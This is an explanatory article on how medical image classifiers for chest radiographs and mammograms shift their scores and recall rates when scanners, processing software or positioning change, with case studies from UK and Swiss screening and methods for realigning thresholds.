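# Stability of medical image classifiers under changes in image acquisition, and how reliance on non-causal texture is exposed

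## How a medical image is made and how a classifier turns it into a decision

A medical image classifier is a computer program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and returns a number for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Hospitals use classifiers to decide which images a radiologist should read first, and breast screening programmes use them to help choose which women to call back for more tests. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers on past images until the output matches the diagnoses.

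A medical image depends on both the patient and how the image was produced. Pathology means the disease process and its visible signs. Acquisition means everything between the patient and the stored image: the positioning, the protocol (the machine's settings), the detector and the processing software. A classifier is stable to the extent that its output stays the same when acquisition changes and the patient does not. An unstable classifier can call healthy people back for more tests or miss sick ones after only a software update, and its instability may be a sign that it relied on something other than disease.

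Changes in image acquisition come from a few physical or processing parameters that act on many pixels together, whereas independent pixel noise alters each pixel separately. For example, moving the X-ray tube closer to the patient enlarges the whole heart shadow, and changing the contrast curve shifts grey values across the entire picture. This section follows one chest radiograph from patient to score to show, without equations, what each step does to the picture.

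### Positioning and protocol

A chest radiograph records X-rays that travel from a tube through the chest to a detector. Bone stops more of them than air-filled lung does. The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Chest Radiography* describes the routine view, called posteroanterior or PA. The patient stands and breathes in fully, the beam enters from behind, and the tube is at least 72 inches (1.8 metres) from the detector. A patient too ill to stand gets an anteroposterior or AP view instead, sitting or lying down, with the beam entering from the front and often from only 40 inches away.

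The heart lies towards the front of the chest, so in the AP view it is farther from the detector and its shadow is wider. For example, with the tube 72 inches from the detector, a heart three inches from the detector casts a shadow about 4% too wide. With the tube at 40 inches and the heart six inches away, the shadow is about 18% too wide. Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, the greatest width of the heart divided by the greatest inner width of the chest, and read a value above 0.5 as a sign of enlargement. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Truszkiewicz, Poręba and Gać, 2021) advises measuring it on PA images only. Even on PA images, the ratio is higher when the patient has breathed out.

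According to *AI-based radiodiagnosis using chest X-rays*, a review, the heart looks larger on a PA image if the patient has turned to the left and smaller if the patient has turned to the right. *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease* gives clinicians two quick checks. The inner ends of the collarbones should be equally far from the spine if the patient is not rotated, and at least ten ribs should be visible at the back through the lung if the patient has taken a good breath. According to the same guide, the shoulder blades show over the upper lungs in an AP view, which makes the view easy to recognise from anatomy alone.

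According to *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*, lying down also shifts blood towards the top of the lungs, which is considered normal on a supine AP image but abnormal on a PA one. Lying down also makes fluid around the lung hard to distinguish from disease within it, and escaped air around the lung hard to see.

Positioning is often imperfect even when patients can stand and cooperate. In *Application of multi-scale feature extraction and explainable machine learning* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists judged 1,926 standing PA radiographs from one hospital in Xi'an, China. They failed 76% of the images because a shoulder blade overlapped the lung or the collarbones were not level and symmetrical. Many of those images were presumably still good enough to read, but they show how much positioning varies within one hospital that follows a single protocol.

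The technologist then sets the exposure. For an adult PA image, the American College of Radiology recommends a tube voltage of 120 to 150 kilovolts. This is high enough for the beam to pass through the ribs, so they stand out less and the lung behind them is visible. The College also asks for an exposure of at most 40 milliseconds, which limits blur from the beating heart, and for an anti-scatter grid or an equivalent. The grid is a set of thin lead strips in front of the detector that stops X-rays scattered by tissue, which would otherwise make the image hazy.

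Dose has a less obvious effect. On film, too little radiation gave a visibly pale picture. Digital systems rescale the brightness, so the American College of Radiology's *ACR–AAPM–SIIM–SPR Practice Parameter for Digital Radiography* warns that brightness and contrast are a poor guide to the exposure. Fewer X-rays still mean more random variation from pixel to pixel, so a low-dose image can have normal brightness but extra grain, a fine pattern that a casual viewer is unlikely to look for.

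### Detector and processing

Some detectors store the image in a phosphor plate that a laser later reads out, and others turn the X-rays into an electronic signal immediately. These detectors differ in resolution and noise. Mah, Samei and Peck (2001), in *Evaluation of a quality control phantom for digital chest radiography*, imaged a test object of copper and aluminium on several systems. The coarsest system could separate 2.6 pairs of lines per millimetre and the finest 4, so the thinnest lines they could distinguish were roughly 0.19 and 0.13 millimetres wide. Those machines are a generation old, but in any mixed set of detectors, one will still show a thin line that another blurs away.

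Digital detectors register a far wider range of exposures than film did, and as *Advances in multiscale image processing and its effects on image quality* explains, the unprocessed image seems to lack contrast as a result. Software assigns each raw value a shade of grey using a look-up table, which is in effect a contrast curve. A curve that is steep over the lung values brings out faint shadows there but leaves fewer shades for the heart and spine. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) gathered images from 39 centres in seven countries and found that applying the look-up tables made images from different manufacturers more alike. Exporting pixel values without applying the table can therefore make manufacturers' images differ more in a research dataset than they do when clinicians read them.

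The next step is edge enhancement, often by unsharp masking, which *Evaluating the impact of view position in X-ray imaging* describes. The software subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the original, which leaves only edges and fine detail, and then adds that detail back to the original. The radius setting controls how wide a band changes around each edge, and the amount setting controls how strongly it changes. The process amplifies noise as well as anatomical structures such as airway walls.

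Fujikawa, Matsuoka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of image quality in pediatric portable chest radiographs*, processed the same radiographs of 101 children in four ways: plain, with edge enhancement, with noise reduction, and with both. In a magnified example, the lung looked grainier after edge enhancement alone, while the combination made fine airways stand out. Two radiologists rated the visibility of small airways at 3.44 out of 5 on the plain images and 4.64 on the images with both. Software accounts for the whole difference because all four versions came from the same exposures.

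Hospitals can see little of these steps. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* reports that manufacturers usually check the quality of the default processing themselves, out of the user's reach, and *Contemporary research in digital radiography* reports that imaging departments rarely adjust the defaults. The American College of Radiology wants the file's header to record voltage, distance, exposure and the processing algorithm, but in practice headers are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Selby and colleagues found that the field describing the image named the view in only 56.5% of cases, and that relying on it would have mistaken a side view for a frontal one in 2.9% of the cases where it did.

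Developers usually then process the image in two further steps. A radiograph often has 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 shades, and converting it to 8 bits leaves 256, so every sixteen neighbouring shades merge into one and very faint differences vanish. The image is then shrunk to the size the network accepts. *Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reduced radiographs from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 512 by 512 for one task and 256 by 256 for another. At the smaller size, each pixel replaces sixteen original ones, and most of the finest detail disappears, including both hairline scars and detector grain.

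Other kinds of imaging involve a similar chain of steps. *Breast Imaging Physics in Mammography (Part II)* illustrates how one look-up table brings out the thin outer tissue of the breast but reduces contrast in the interior, while another does the reverse. In computed tomography (CT), which reconstructs slices of the body from X-rays taken at many angles, the dose, slice thickness and reconstruction filter affect grain and sharpness. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), the field strength and the timing of the radio pulses determine which tissues look bright. In images of stained tissue slides, the section thickness, dye batch and slide scanner affect colour and sharpness.

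### From image to score, and from score to call

To train a classifier, developers collect images with labels such as "lung mass" or "no lung mass". The network turns each image into a score between 0 and 1, and a formula called the loss penalises wrong scores. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A diseased image with a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and one with a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Over many passes through the images, an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers to lower the loss. The loss does not depend on where in the image the evidence lay or whether it had anything to do with disease.

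Developers often vary the training images artificially. Juodelyte and colleagues rotated their training images by up to 10 degrees and shifted, sheared and zoomed them slightly. These changes imitate some variation in positioning but none in dose, detector or edge enhancement.

A classifier turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. The cardiothoracic ratio is a very simple example, in which the ratio is the score and a heart is called "enlarged" if the ratio is above 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people whom the test calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it calls negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The operating point is the threshold in use, together with the sensitivity and specificity it gives. For a simple comparison model that grades positioning, Ma and colleagues chose thresholds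 that maximised sensitivity plus specificity. This common rule treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which is seldom what screening programmes want.

Suppose a programme screens 1,000 women, of whom 10 have cancer. At a sensitivity of 90% the classifier flags 9 of the 10, and at a specificity of 90% it also flags 99 of the 990 healthy women. The recall rate, the share of screened people called back for further tests, is then 108 in 1,000, or 10.8%, if the programme acts on every flag. (Machine-learning papers use "recall" for sensitivity, which is a different quantity.)

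The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how well the scores work as probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 20% of images with scores near 0.2 should come from people with the disease.

A change in acquisition can affect some of these measures and not others. If new processing software raises every score by the same amount, the ranking of the scores and the AUROC stay the same. But if the increase puts another 99 healthy women above the old threshold, specificity falls to 80% and the recall rate rises to about 21%. The scores are also no longer calibrated, because a score of 0.2 no longer corresponds to a 20% risk.

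One remedy is to adjust the threshold when the acquisition changes. Truszkiewicz and colleagues report one such proposal for AP images, which raises the cut-off for the cardiothoracic ratio to 0.55 and adds a minimum heart width. Its sensitivity was 92% and its specificity 96%, though in a selected group of patients. The direction of this correction is obvious from the geometry, but for a neural network it has to be measured.

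The flip rate is the share of images whose positive or negative call changes after a change in acquisition. It does not measure how far the score moves. With a threshold of 0.5, a move from 0.48 to 0.52 counts as a flip, but a larger move from 0.10 to 0.30 does not.

### Texture, non-causal features and shortcuts

Texture means fine-scale patterns of intensity, such as faint lines, mesh and grain. Scarring of the lung's supporting tissue produces a fine network of lines, so texture can be a direct sign of disease. Detector noise also produces texture, and edge enhancement strengthens any fine pattern already in the image. *Enhanced pneumothorax visualization in ICU patients using portable chest radiography* describes commercial software that deliberately accentuates the difference in texture between the lung and air that has escaped from it.

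Image processing can mislead experienced radiologists. In *The Effect Of Digital Unsharp Masking On The Detectability Of Interstitial Infiltrates*, MacMahon, Vyborny and colleagues (1985) gave radiologists images with and without unsharp masking. With masking, the radiologists were worse at identifying interstitial infiltrates, which are abnormal material in the lung's supporting tissue, and tended to report more that were not there. Preliminary data suggested that masking improved detection of escaped air around the lung, which often shows as a single thin line. AuntMinnie's *DR image processing produces mixed CAD results* describes a similar trade-off for early detection software in a 2008 study from Beijing, where certain kinds of processing helped a program find more lung nodules but also increased its false positives.

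The fine texture a classifier responds to may come from scar tissue, or from the detector or the software. Responding to texture is therefore not a fault in itself, but the source of the texture can't be determined from the classifier's score alone.

A non-causal feature is an image feature that correlates with the label in the data but is not caused by the disease. The AP view is an example. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 frontal radiographs from a public dataset from the US National Institutes of Health, ChestX-ray14. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds that an image was labelled "consolidation" (lung filled with fluid or other material) were 3.27 times as high in AP as in PA views. The ratio was 1.66 for fluid around the lung and 1.19 for an enlarged heart.

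Pneumonia is associated with the AP view, in which X-rays enter from the front, because staff image patients in bed when they are too sick to stand. Yayan cautions that this is only part of the explanation. Lying down also makes some shadows more conspicuous, and the AP view magnifies the heart. Both effects could influence the radiologists' reports from which the labels came. Separating these influences would require AP and PA images of the same patients, which the collection did not include.

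A non-causal feature becomes a shortcut when a trained model uses it to predict the label. In the AP view, a model could use the shoulder blades over the lungs, the wider heart or the letters that sometimes appear on the image. When Selby and colleagues trained a network to recognise the view from unaltered radiographs, its accuracy fell once they removed the text, so it had relied partly on the lettering. A pneumonia classifier that used the same cues would give bedside patients higher scores whatever the state of their lungs. This would raise its AUROC on further images from the same hospital, because the sick are imaged in bed there too, but it would cause false alarms at a hospital that takes bedside images of patients with healthy lungs, for example after a hip operation.

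## Deployed systems: what happened when scanners or their software changed

Breast screening has produced the clearest records of how classifiers behave when imaging equipment changes. Programmes image large numbers of mostly healthy women on a few models of scanner and track how many they recall, so a jump in a classifier's output is easy to notice. In the UK, two people normally read each mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements through arbitration. Developers often propose replacing one of the two readers with a classifier. Each unnecessary flag then adds work for the panel, and some lead to hospital visits for healthy women.

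### A newer scanner model and a silent trial in London

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google classifier in two stages. They first ran it on stored mammograms of 115,973 women from five National Health Service (NHS) screening services, mostly from 2015 and 2016, and compared its results with the cancers diagnosed over the next 39 months. The classifier had a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 44% and 95.2% for the first human reader. Both sensitivities look low because the count includes cancers found only between screening rounds or at the next round.

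The classifier performed similarly on machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens, but its recall rate differed between two Hologic models. It would have recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on the older Lorad Selenia and 10.9% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 11.8%) of the 4,692 imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the two machines imaged different women, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effect of the machine from differences between the women.

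For the second stage, the team connected the classifier to two London services with 12 screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024. It ran silently, scoring the mammograms of 9,266 women without affecting their care. The team had set the operating point for each service using historical images, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks the classifier's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

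The team wanted the classifier's recall rate to exceed the first reader's by no more than two percentage points, so they recalibrated it to a more specific operating point. Human first readers recalled 4.7% at both services. The classifier's rate fell to 6.7% at the first service, which met the target, and to 10% at the second, which missed it by more than three points.

The AUROC, measured for each breast separately, was 0.98 on both the live and stored images when the team used comparable definitions of cancer. A hospital that judged the classifier by AUROC alone would have concluded that nothing had changed. It would also have had to wait for diagnoses, which are needed to calculate AUROC but not the recall rate. This is why Kelly and colleagues monitored the recall rate.

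The London figures are weaker evidence about scanners than they first appear. The live images were taken eight years after those used to set the operating point. Newer Hologic machines had arrived in that time, but the human readers' specificity had also risen, especially at the second service. Cancer was more common after recalibration than before it, and the mix of women varied considerably from week to week. The live stage included only 73 cancers, too few for a precise estimate of sensitivity. Kelly and colleagues write that changes in machine type doubled the recall rate, but the two figures from the stored images show a rise of about 73%. Nobody has measured how much of the London excess came from the machines.

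The proportion of women recalled also differs from the classifier's own recall rate, because people usually make the final decision. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that recall fell by 20% in a Danish programme that used AI and rose by 13% in a Spanish one. It attributes the direction of the change to the choice of threshold and the arbitration rules, not to the algorithm. If so, a threshold that no longer fits the images could undo the benefit of a good classifier.

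### A software update in Aberdeen

An earlier case comes from NHS Grampian, the health service for the area around Aberdeen in Scotland. Researchers there ran Mia, a commercial classifier, on mammograms from 55,916 screening visits between April 2016 and March 2019. Its developer, Kheiron Medical Technologies, had trained and tested Mia on mammograms from four manufacturers' machines. These included Hologic's Lorad Selenia, but nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine Grampian used.

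At the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of the 45,444 women in the test set, while the service recalled about 5%. The threshold was far too low for these images, but Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95, and it flagged 298 of the 303 cancers that screening had found.

Kheiron then used a separate set of screens from the same service to choose a higher threshold. At this threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, at different times. According to the image headers, each jump coincided with an update of that machine's software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate ranged from 8.3% to 13.2% on the old version and from 23.8% to 38.6% on the new one, roughly a threefold rise, although Mia itself had not changed. The first human reader's monthly rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the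 update and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it.

Kheiron finally set a separate threshold for each software version, 0.2712 for the old and 0.4319 for the new. These thresholds lowered Mia's overall recall rate to 13.0% and reduced the number of cancers it flagged from 298 to 277. The first human reader flagged fewer cancers, 261, but recalled only 5.4% of the women.

The Aberdeen evidence is stronger than the London evidence because the machines were updated on different dates. A change in the population or in referral habits would not have coincided with each machine's update, so the software is by far the most likely cause. It is less certain which part of the update was responsible, because it contained several enhancements and nobody processed the same exposures with both versions. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect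 the Output*, describe the case as a change in sharpness that people could hardly see. They also put the rise at about fourfold and link it to a later software version, which does not match the versions in the Aberdeen image headers.

Although the update clearly triggered the jump in Mia's recall rate, the jump does not prove that Mia used a shortcut. Some breast cancers show as clusters of tiny calcium specks, and others as masses with fine spikes at the edge. Sharpening makes such details more conspicuous, including harmless ones, so a classifier that relied entirely on real signs of disease could give higher scores and recall more patients after the update. A classifier that had learned to associate cancer with a certain kind of detector grain could do the same. Telling the two apart requires controlled changes to images of the same patient.

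The Aberdeen service paused all changes to scanner hardware and software during a 2023 study that used a later version of Mia on 10,889 women (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Kheiron recommended recalibrating Mia beforehand, but time and governance rules did not allow it, so the team reused thresholds from the earlier data. Mia's recall rate was 14.6%, compared with 13.0% in the earlier evaluation. The team could not say whether ordinary variation or a software change between the two studies explained the difference. The service could pause updates for a seven-month study, but a hospital could hardly do so for as long as it uses a classifier.

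### Why false recalls can rise while AUROC stays the same

An invented example shows how many more healthy women can be sent for tests when every score rises by the same amount. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for healthy women and 2.5 for women with cancer. These scores can take any value, like those inside a network before its last step converts them to values between 0 and 1. The threshold is 1.645, which 5% of healthy women and 80% of women with cancer exceed.

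A software update now adds 0.5 to every score. A healthy woman crosses the threshold with an original score of only 1.145, and 12.6% of healthy women score at least that high. Sensitivity also rises, to 91%. Among 1,000 women, 10 of whom have cancer, the classifier finds about one more cancer and recalls about 75 more healthy women.

The difference between the scores of a random woman with cancer and a random healthy woman has mean 2.5 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(2.5/√2), or 0.96, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding 0.5 to both scores leaves their difference unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.96.

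| Change in scores, with the threshold still at 1.645 | Healthy women recalled | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 80% | 0.96 |
| All scores rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 91% | 0.96 |
| All scores fall by 0.5 | 1.6% | 64% | 0.96 |
| Only healthy women's scores rise by 0.5 | 12.6% | 80% | 0.92 |

If every score rises by 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.5 restores the original performance, but no threshold can do so if only the healthy women's scores rise, because the two groups then overlap more. In that case, a threshold of 2.145 would bring false recalls back to 5%, but sensitivity would be only 64%. A fall in all the scores is the most dangerous change for a screening programme to overlook, because fewer recalls make the workload seem to improve while the classifier misses more cancers.

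### When a new threshold is not enough

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, found low scores of this kind in a Swiss screening programme. They ran iCAD's commercial classifier, ProFound AI, which gives scores from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from one Siemens model, one GE model and one Philips model. The median score was 10 on the Siemens machines, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. Among cancers that the programme had detected, the medians were 75, 74 and 28.

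The team chose thresholds with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The best single threshold for all machines was 23. At that threshold, the classifier failed to flag 2 of 62 screen-detected cancers on Siemens machines, 2 of 20 on GE machines and 12 of 33 on Philips machines. A separate threshold of 16 for the Philips machines reduced the misses there from 12 to 8, still almost a quarter of the cancers.

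The machines were used on different women, but this explains little of the gap. After the team adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors, Philips scores were still about 10 points lower on average. There were few cancers, and the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same data, which tends to make them look better than they would on new women. An iCAD executive told the team that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Blum and colleagues suspect that too little training on Philips images caused the problem, but did not test this.

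Not every classifier gives Philips images lower scores. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested three classifiers on a large Swedish collection of GE and Philips mammograms. Setting the threshold on GE images and applying it to Philips images increased false positives by 63% for one classifier and 442% for another. With the threshold set on Philips images and applied to GE images, the classifiers would have detected between 13% and 33% fewer cancers. All three ranked women better on Philips images than on GE images. The direction of an error therefore depends on the combination of classifier and scanner, and a hospital cannot predict it from the scanner's brand.

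Schurz and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the women screened while keeping the machines the same. When they set a threshold using only women in their forties and applied it to the full age range, false positives rose by 130% to 232%. A mismatch in breast density between the two groups also affected the results. A hospital that sees a classifier's recall rate rise should therefore check for changes in who is being screened as well as changes to the scanners.

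*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (Cai, Golatta and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of ultrasound software on the same patients. The study used shear wave elastography, which measures how fast a wave travels through a breast lump. Waves travel faster in stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiff. The team trained several models on 1,288 patients measured with the original software, then tested them on 385 other patients measured with both the original software and an update. The average speed in the first measurement was 2.95 metres per second with the old software and 4.80 with the new.

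With the update, the AUROC of a logistic regression model rose from 0.902 to 0.941, and that of a model built from decision trees rose from 0.872 to 0.934. The AUROC of a third model, MARS, fell from 0.894 to 0.847, although the evidence for this fall was borderline (p = 0.045). The manufacturer had widened the range of speeds that the software could report, partly to separate benign lumps from malignant ones more clearly, so the apparent fall is more surprising than the two rises. The models used measured speeds and patient details such as age rather than image pixels, so the study did not test reliance on texture. It does show that a software update can change how a model ranks patients as well as the level of its scores.

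### How much scanner settings vary

Mackenzie and colleagues studied how much mammography machines differ across the UK. They asked 35 medical physics services, which check the quality of the equipment, for header data from images of a standard test object. Twenty-eight replied, with data on 498 machines of seven models from January 2023 to February 2024. Within each model, the machines ran between two and seven versions of the workstation software and between three and ten versions or settings of image processing.

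Some of this variety was deliberate. Each of the five screening units with Fujifilm machines had its own processing settings. Siemens engineers can adjust the dose at a unit's request, and the Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard dose. About a third used the standard setting, and most of the others used a higher dose, which reduces grain but lengthens the exposure. The anti-scatter grids also differed. About 78% of the Selenia Dimensions machines had a grid with a honeycomb-like cellular design, while every machine of a newer Hologic model had a grid of parallel strips.

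The team also followed 26 Hologic machines at one physics service from 2011 to 2024. The machines ran between two and six software versions at any one time. One version lasted ten years, and others only a year or two. One release raised the dose for thinner breasts and added an option that changed how the skin edge looked. Manufacturers usually publish notes on such changes, but Mackenzie and colleagues found that the notes were sometimes incomplete. A hospital also cannot always reverse an update that turns out badly.

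In one case, Mackenzie and colleagues could see the effect directly. A physics service had imaged the same test object on the same Fujifilm machine five months apart, with nearly identical exposures. The software and processing settings had changed in between, and the later image had visibly higher contrast. However, Mackenzie and colleagues ran no classifier on any of the images, and a plastic test object differs from a breast. The audit's figures therefore count changes that could affect a classifier, without showing how many do.

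Classifiers are also likely to lag behind changes in scanners and their software, because developers ideally count a mammogram as normal only after the woman's next screen is clear, which in the UK is three years later. By the time a training set is complete, some of the software that produced its images may no longer be in use. Mackenzie and colleagues argue for training on unprocessed images, which contain more information and change less between software versions. Hospitals seldom keep those images, so this would require new storage and a second route for data through the department.

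### Realigning scores without diagnoses

Choosing a new threshold normally requires images with known diagnoses, which take months or years to collect in screening. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) proposed Unsupervised Prediction Alignment, a method that needs only the classifier's scores.

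1. Take the classifier's scores on a reference set, for which the threshold is known to work, and its scores on recent images from the changed scanner. For each set, calculate the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of images at or below every score.
2. Pair the scores that have the same share of images below them. If 95% of reference images score below 1.6 and 95% of new images score below 2.1, then 2.1 on the new scanner corresponds to 1.6 on the old one. Straight lines fill the gaps between pairs.
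3. Convert every later score from the new scanner in this way and compare the result with the original threshold.

The method converts a new score *s* to F_ref⁻¹(F_new(*s*)), where F_ref and F_new are the two cumulative distributions. In the invented example, the new distribution is the old one moved up by 0.5, so the method subtracts 0.5 from every score, which returns false recalls to 5% and sensitivity to 80%. The conversion preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC does not change. It can undo a uniform shift but cannot help where healthy and diseased patients have become harder to tell apart, as may have happened with the Swiss Philips machines.

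Roschewitz and colleagues trained a network on British mammograms and set its threshold on images from a Hologic machine, scanner A, at the point where sensitivity equalled specificity. They then applied it to three other machines. They repeated each test 500 times, each time drawing 1,000 cases to align the scores and 2,500 different cases to measure the result. On scanner B, an IMS Giotto machine in Hungary, alignment raised Youden's index from 0.295 to 0.651. The index fell slightly on the other two, from 0.599 to 0.594 on scanner C (Siemens) and from 0.644 to 0.640 on scanner D (GE).

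The balance between sensitivity and specificity had also shifted on scanners C and D, and alignment largely restored it. The last two results make the method look pointless on those scanners because Youden's index adds sensitivity and specificity together, so a ten-point loss of specificity and a ten-point gain in sensitivity cancel out. In the invented example, the upward shift even improves the index, from 0.75 to 0.79, although two and a half times as many healthy women are recalled.

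The team also imitated a software update by sharpening the images from scanner A partway through a simulation of 250 cases a week. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed at once, and alignment on the previous two weeks of images soon restored it. As few as 250 cases, which a busy site could collect in days, were enough to correct the shift on the mammography machines. These results come from simulations on stored images, and the team included people from Kheiron, the company that developed Mia. An independent trial in a working hospital would be stronger evidence.

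The method assumes that disease is about as common in the new images as in the reference set. Suppose the scanner in the invented example stays the same, but the clinic begins to image women with symptoms, so the share with cancer rises from 2% to 10%. More scores are now high, as they should be, but alignment forces the new scores into the old distribution, in which only 6.5% exceed the threshold. The correction therefore makes the classifier miss more cancers, lowering its sensitivity from 80% to about 56%.

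Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If the new share of disease is known, users can resample the reference set to match it. If the cause of a shift is unclear, the team advises against automatic correction until someone has investigated. According to the survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the average difference between the original and aligned scores can serve as an alarm for changes in how common the disease is, since it should be zero if nothing has changed. A new scanner would also trigger the alarm, so staff still have to find the cause. If the cause is a change in how common the disease is, the classifier may still need recalibration, according to *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), but matching the old distribution would be the wrong kind of recalibration.

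### What regulators ask about changed inputs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in medical devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks it expects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan can cover new sources of the same kind of input, such as another scanner model, but it governs changes to the classifier, not another company's update to the scanner. In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their life and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate. It sets no numerical limit on how far a score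 or a recall rate may move. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Roschewitz and colleagues accept that automatic realignment would not replace regular audits against human readers, and that a manufacturer would have to agree the procedure with regulators beforehand.

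## Theory: when a prediction should stay the same and what a change in it implies

The jump in recalls at Aberdeen could not show whether the classifier had relied on something other than cancer. Showing that requires a model of how the disease and the imaging machine each affect the image. Researchers have taken such models from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same.

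### How disease and acquisition both reach the image

Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, draw their models as diagrams. An arrow from one quantity to another means that forcing the first to a different value would change the chances of the second. Four quantities are enough here. D is the disease, present or absent. Z is the patient's anatomy on the day, including whatever the disease has done to it, and nobody observes it directly. A is the acquisition, and X is the stored image. Arrows run from D to Z, from Z to X and from A to X. As an equation,

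X = g(Z, A, U),

where g stands for the physics and the processing, and U for chance, such as the random arrival of X-rays at the detector.

Hospital workflow adds an arrow from D to A, because staff choose the equipment partly by how ill the patient is. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) includes such an arrow for effusion, which is fluid around the lung. D and A can also be linked when every patient stands for the X-ray. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used only PA radiographs, which are normally taken standing, of adults from the public collection PadChest. In its evaluation sets, 6.1% of the images from one scanner manufacturer showed pneumonia, compared with 2.0% of those from the other, possibly because the machines served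 different clinics.

A classifier can exploit the link only if the image reveals how it was made, and it usually does. Xing and colleagues trained a small network to tell AP from PA images, and its AUROC on new images was 1.000 to three decimal places. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, explain why this matters with a formula about patient groups that works equally well for scanners:

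P(D | X) = Σₐ P(D | X, A = a) · P(A = a | X).

The last factor is the probability, given the image, that it came from a particular scanner. If this probability is close to 1 for a single scanner, the network can in effect learn a separate rule for each scanner. If the image contains no information about the scanner, the network has to apply one blended rule to all images.

Castro and colleagues define acquisition shift as a change in P(X | Z), the range of images that a given anatomy produces. A new machine or a software update changes it, as in Aberdeen. It also changes when a hospital keeps its machines but uses them for different patients, for example by imaging everyone at the bedside during an outbreak. Each image then resembles those in the training data, but the link between A and D in that data no longer holds.

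A classifier's scores can also shift in much the same way when the disease becomes more common, when it appears differently in the body, or when the population ages. Castro and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer classifier trained on sharp research scans of mostly younger men and then used on scans of older men from ordinary scanners. Age and image quality change together, so a network trained on data with this pattern could learn to predict cancer from image quality.

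Labels can change too. Ianatchkova's student thesis, *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning* (2026), separates the patient's true state from the label that someone assigned. A radiologist reading another hospital's images may seem to grade by a different standard when only the look of the images has changed. To decide whether the image causes the label or the reverse, Castro and colleagues ask whether editing the image beforehand would have changed the label. It would not change a biopsy result, but it might change a radiologist's report. Labels taken from reports, like those of ChestX-ray14, can therefore depend on acquisition, so the requirement for stability has to refer to the disease itself.

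Some of these causes can be separated without new diagnoses. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method that uses a classifier's outputs to estimate how common the disease is in the new images, then adjusts the comparison for this. If the outputs still differ, the images themselves must have changed, though the method does not identify what changed them.

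### The invariance condition

Write X(a) for the image that a patient would have had under acquisition a, with everything else the same. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, whose experiments use text, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant if

f(X(a)) = f(X(a′))

for practically every case and every pair of settings a and a′. For a medical classifier, this means that the same patient gets the same score whichever scanner the hospital uses.

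Nobody can test exactly whether a prediction stays the same when only the acquisition changes, because no two images of a patient differ in acquisition alone. Patients breathe between exposures, and noise differs even between exposures with identical settings. A sensible test compares how much the prediction changes between settings with how much it changes between repeat exposures at the same setting.

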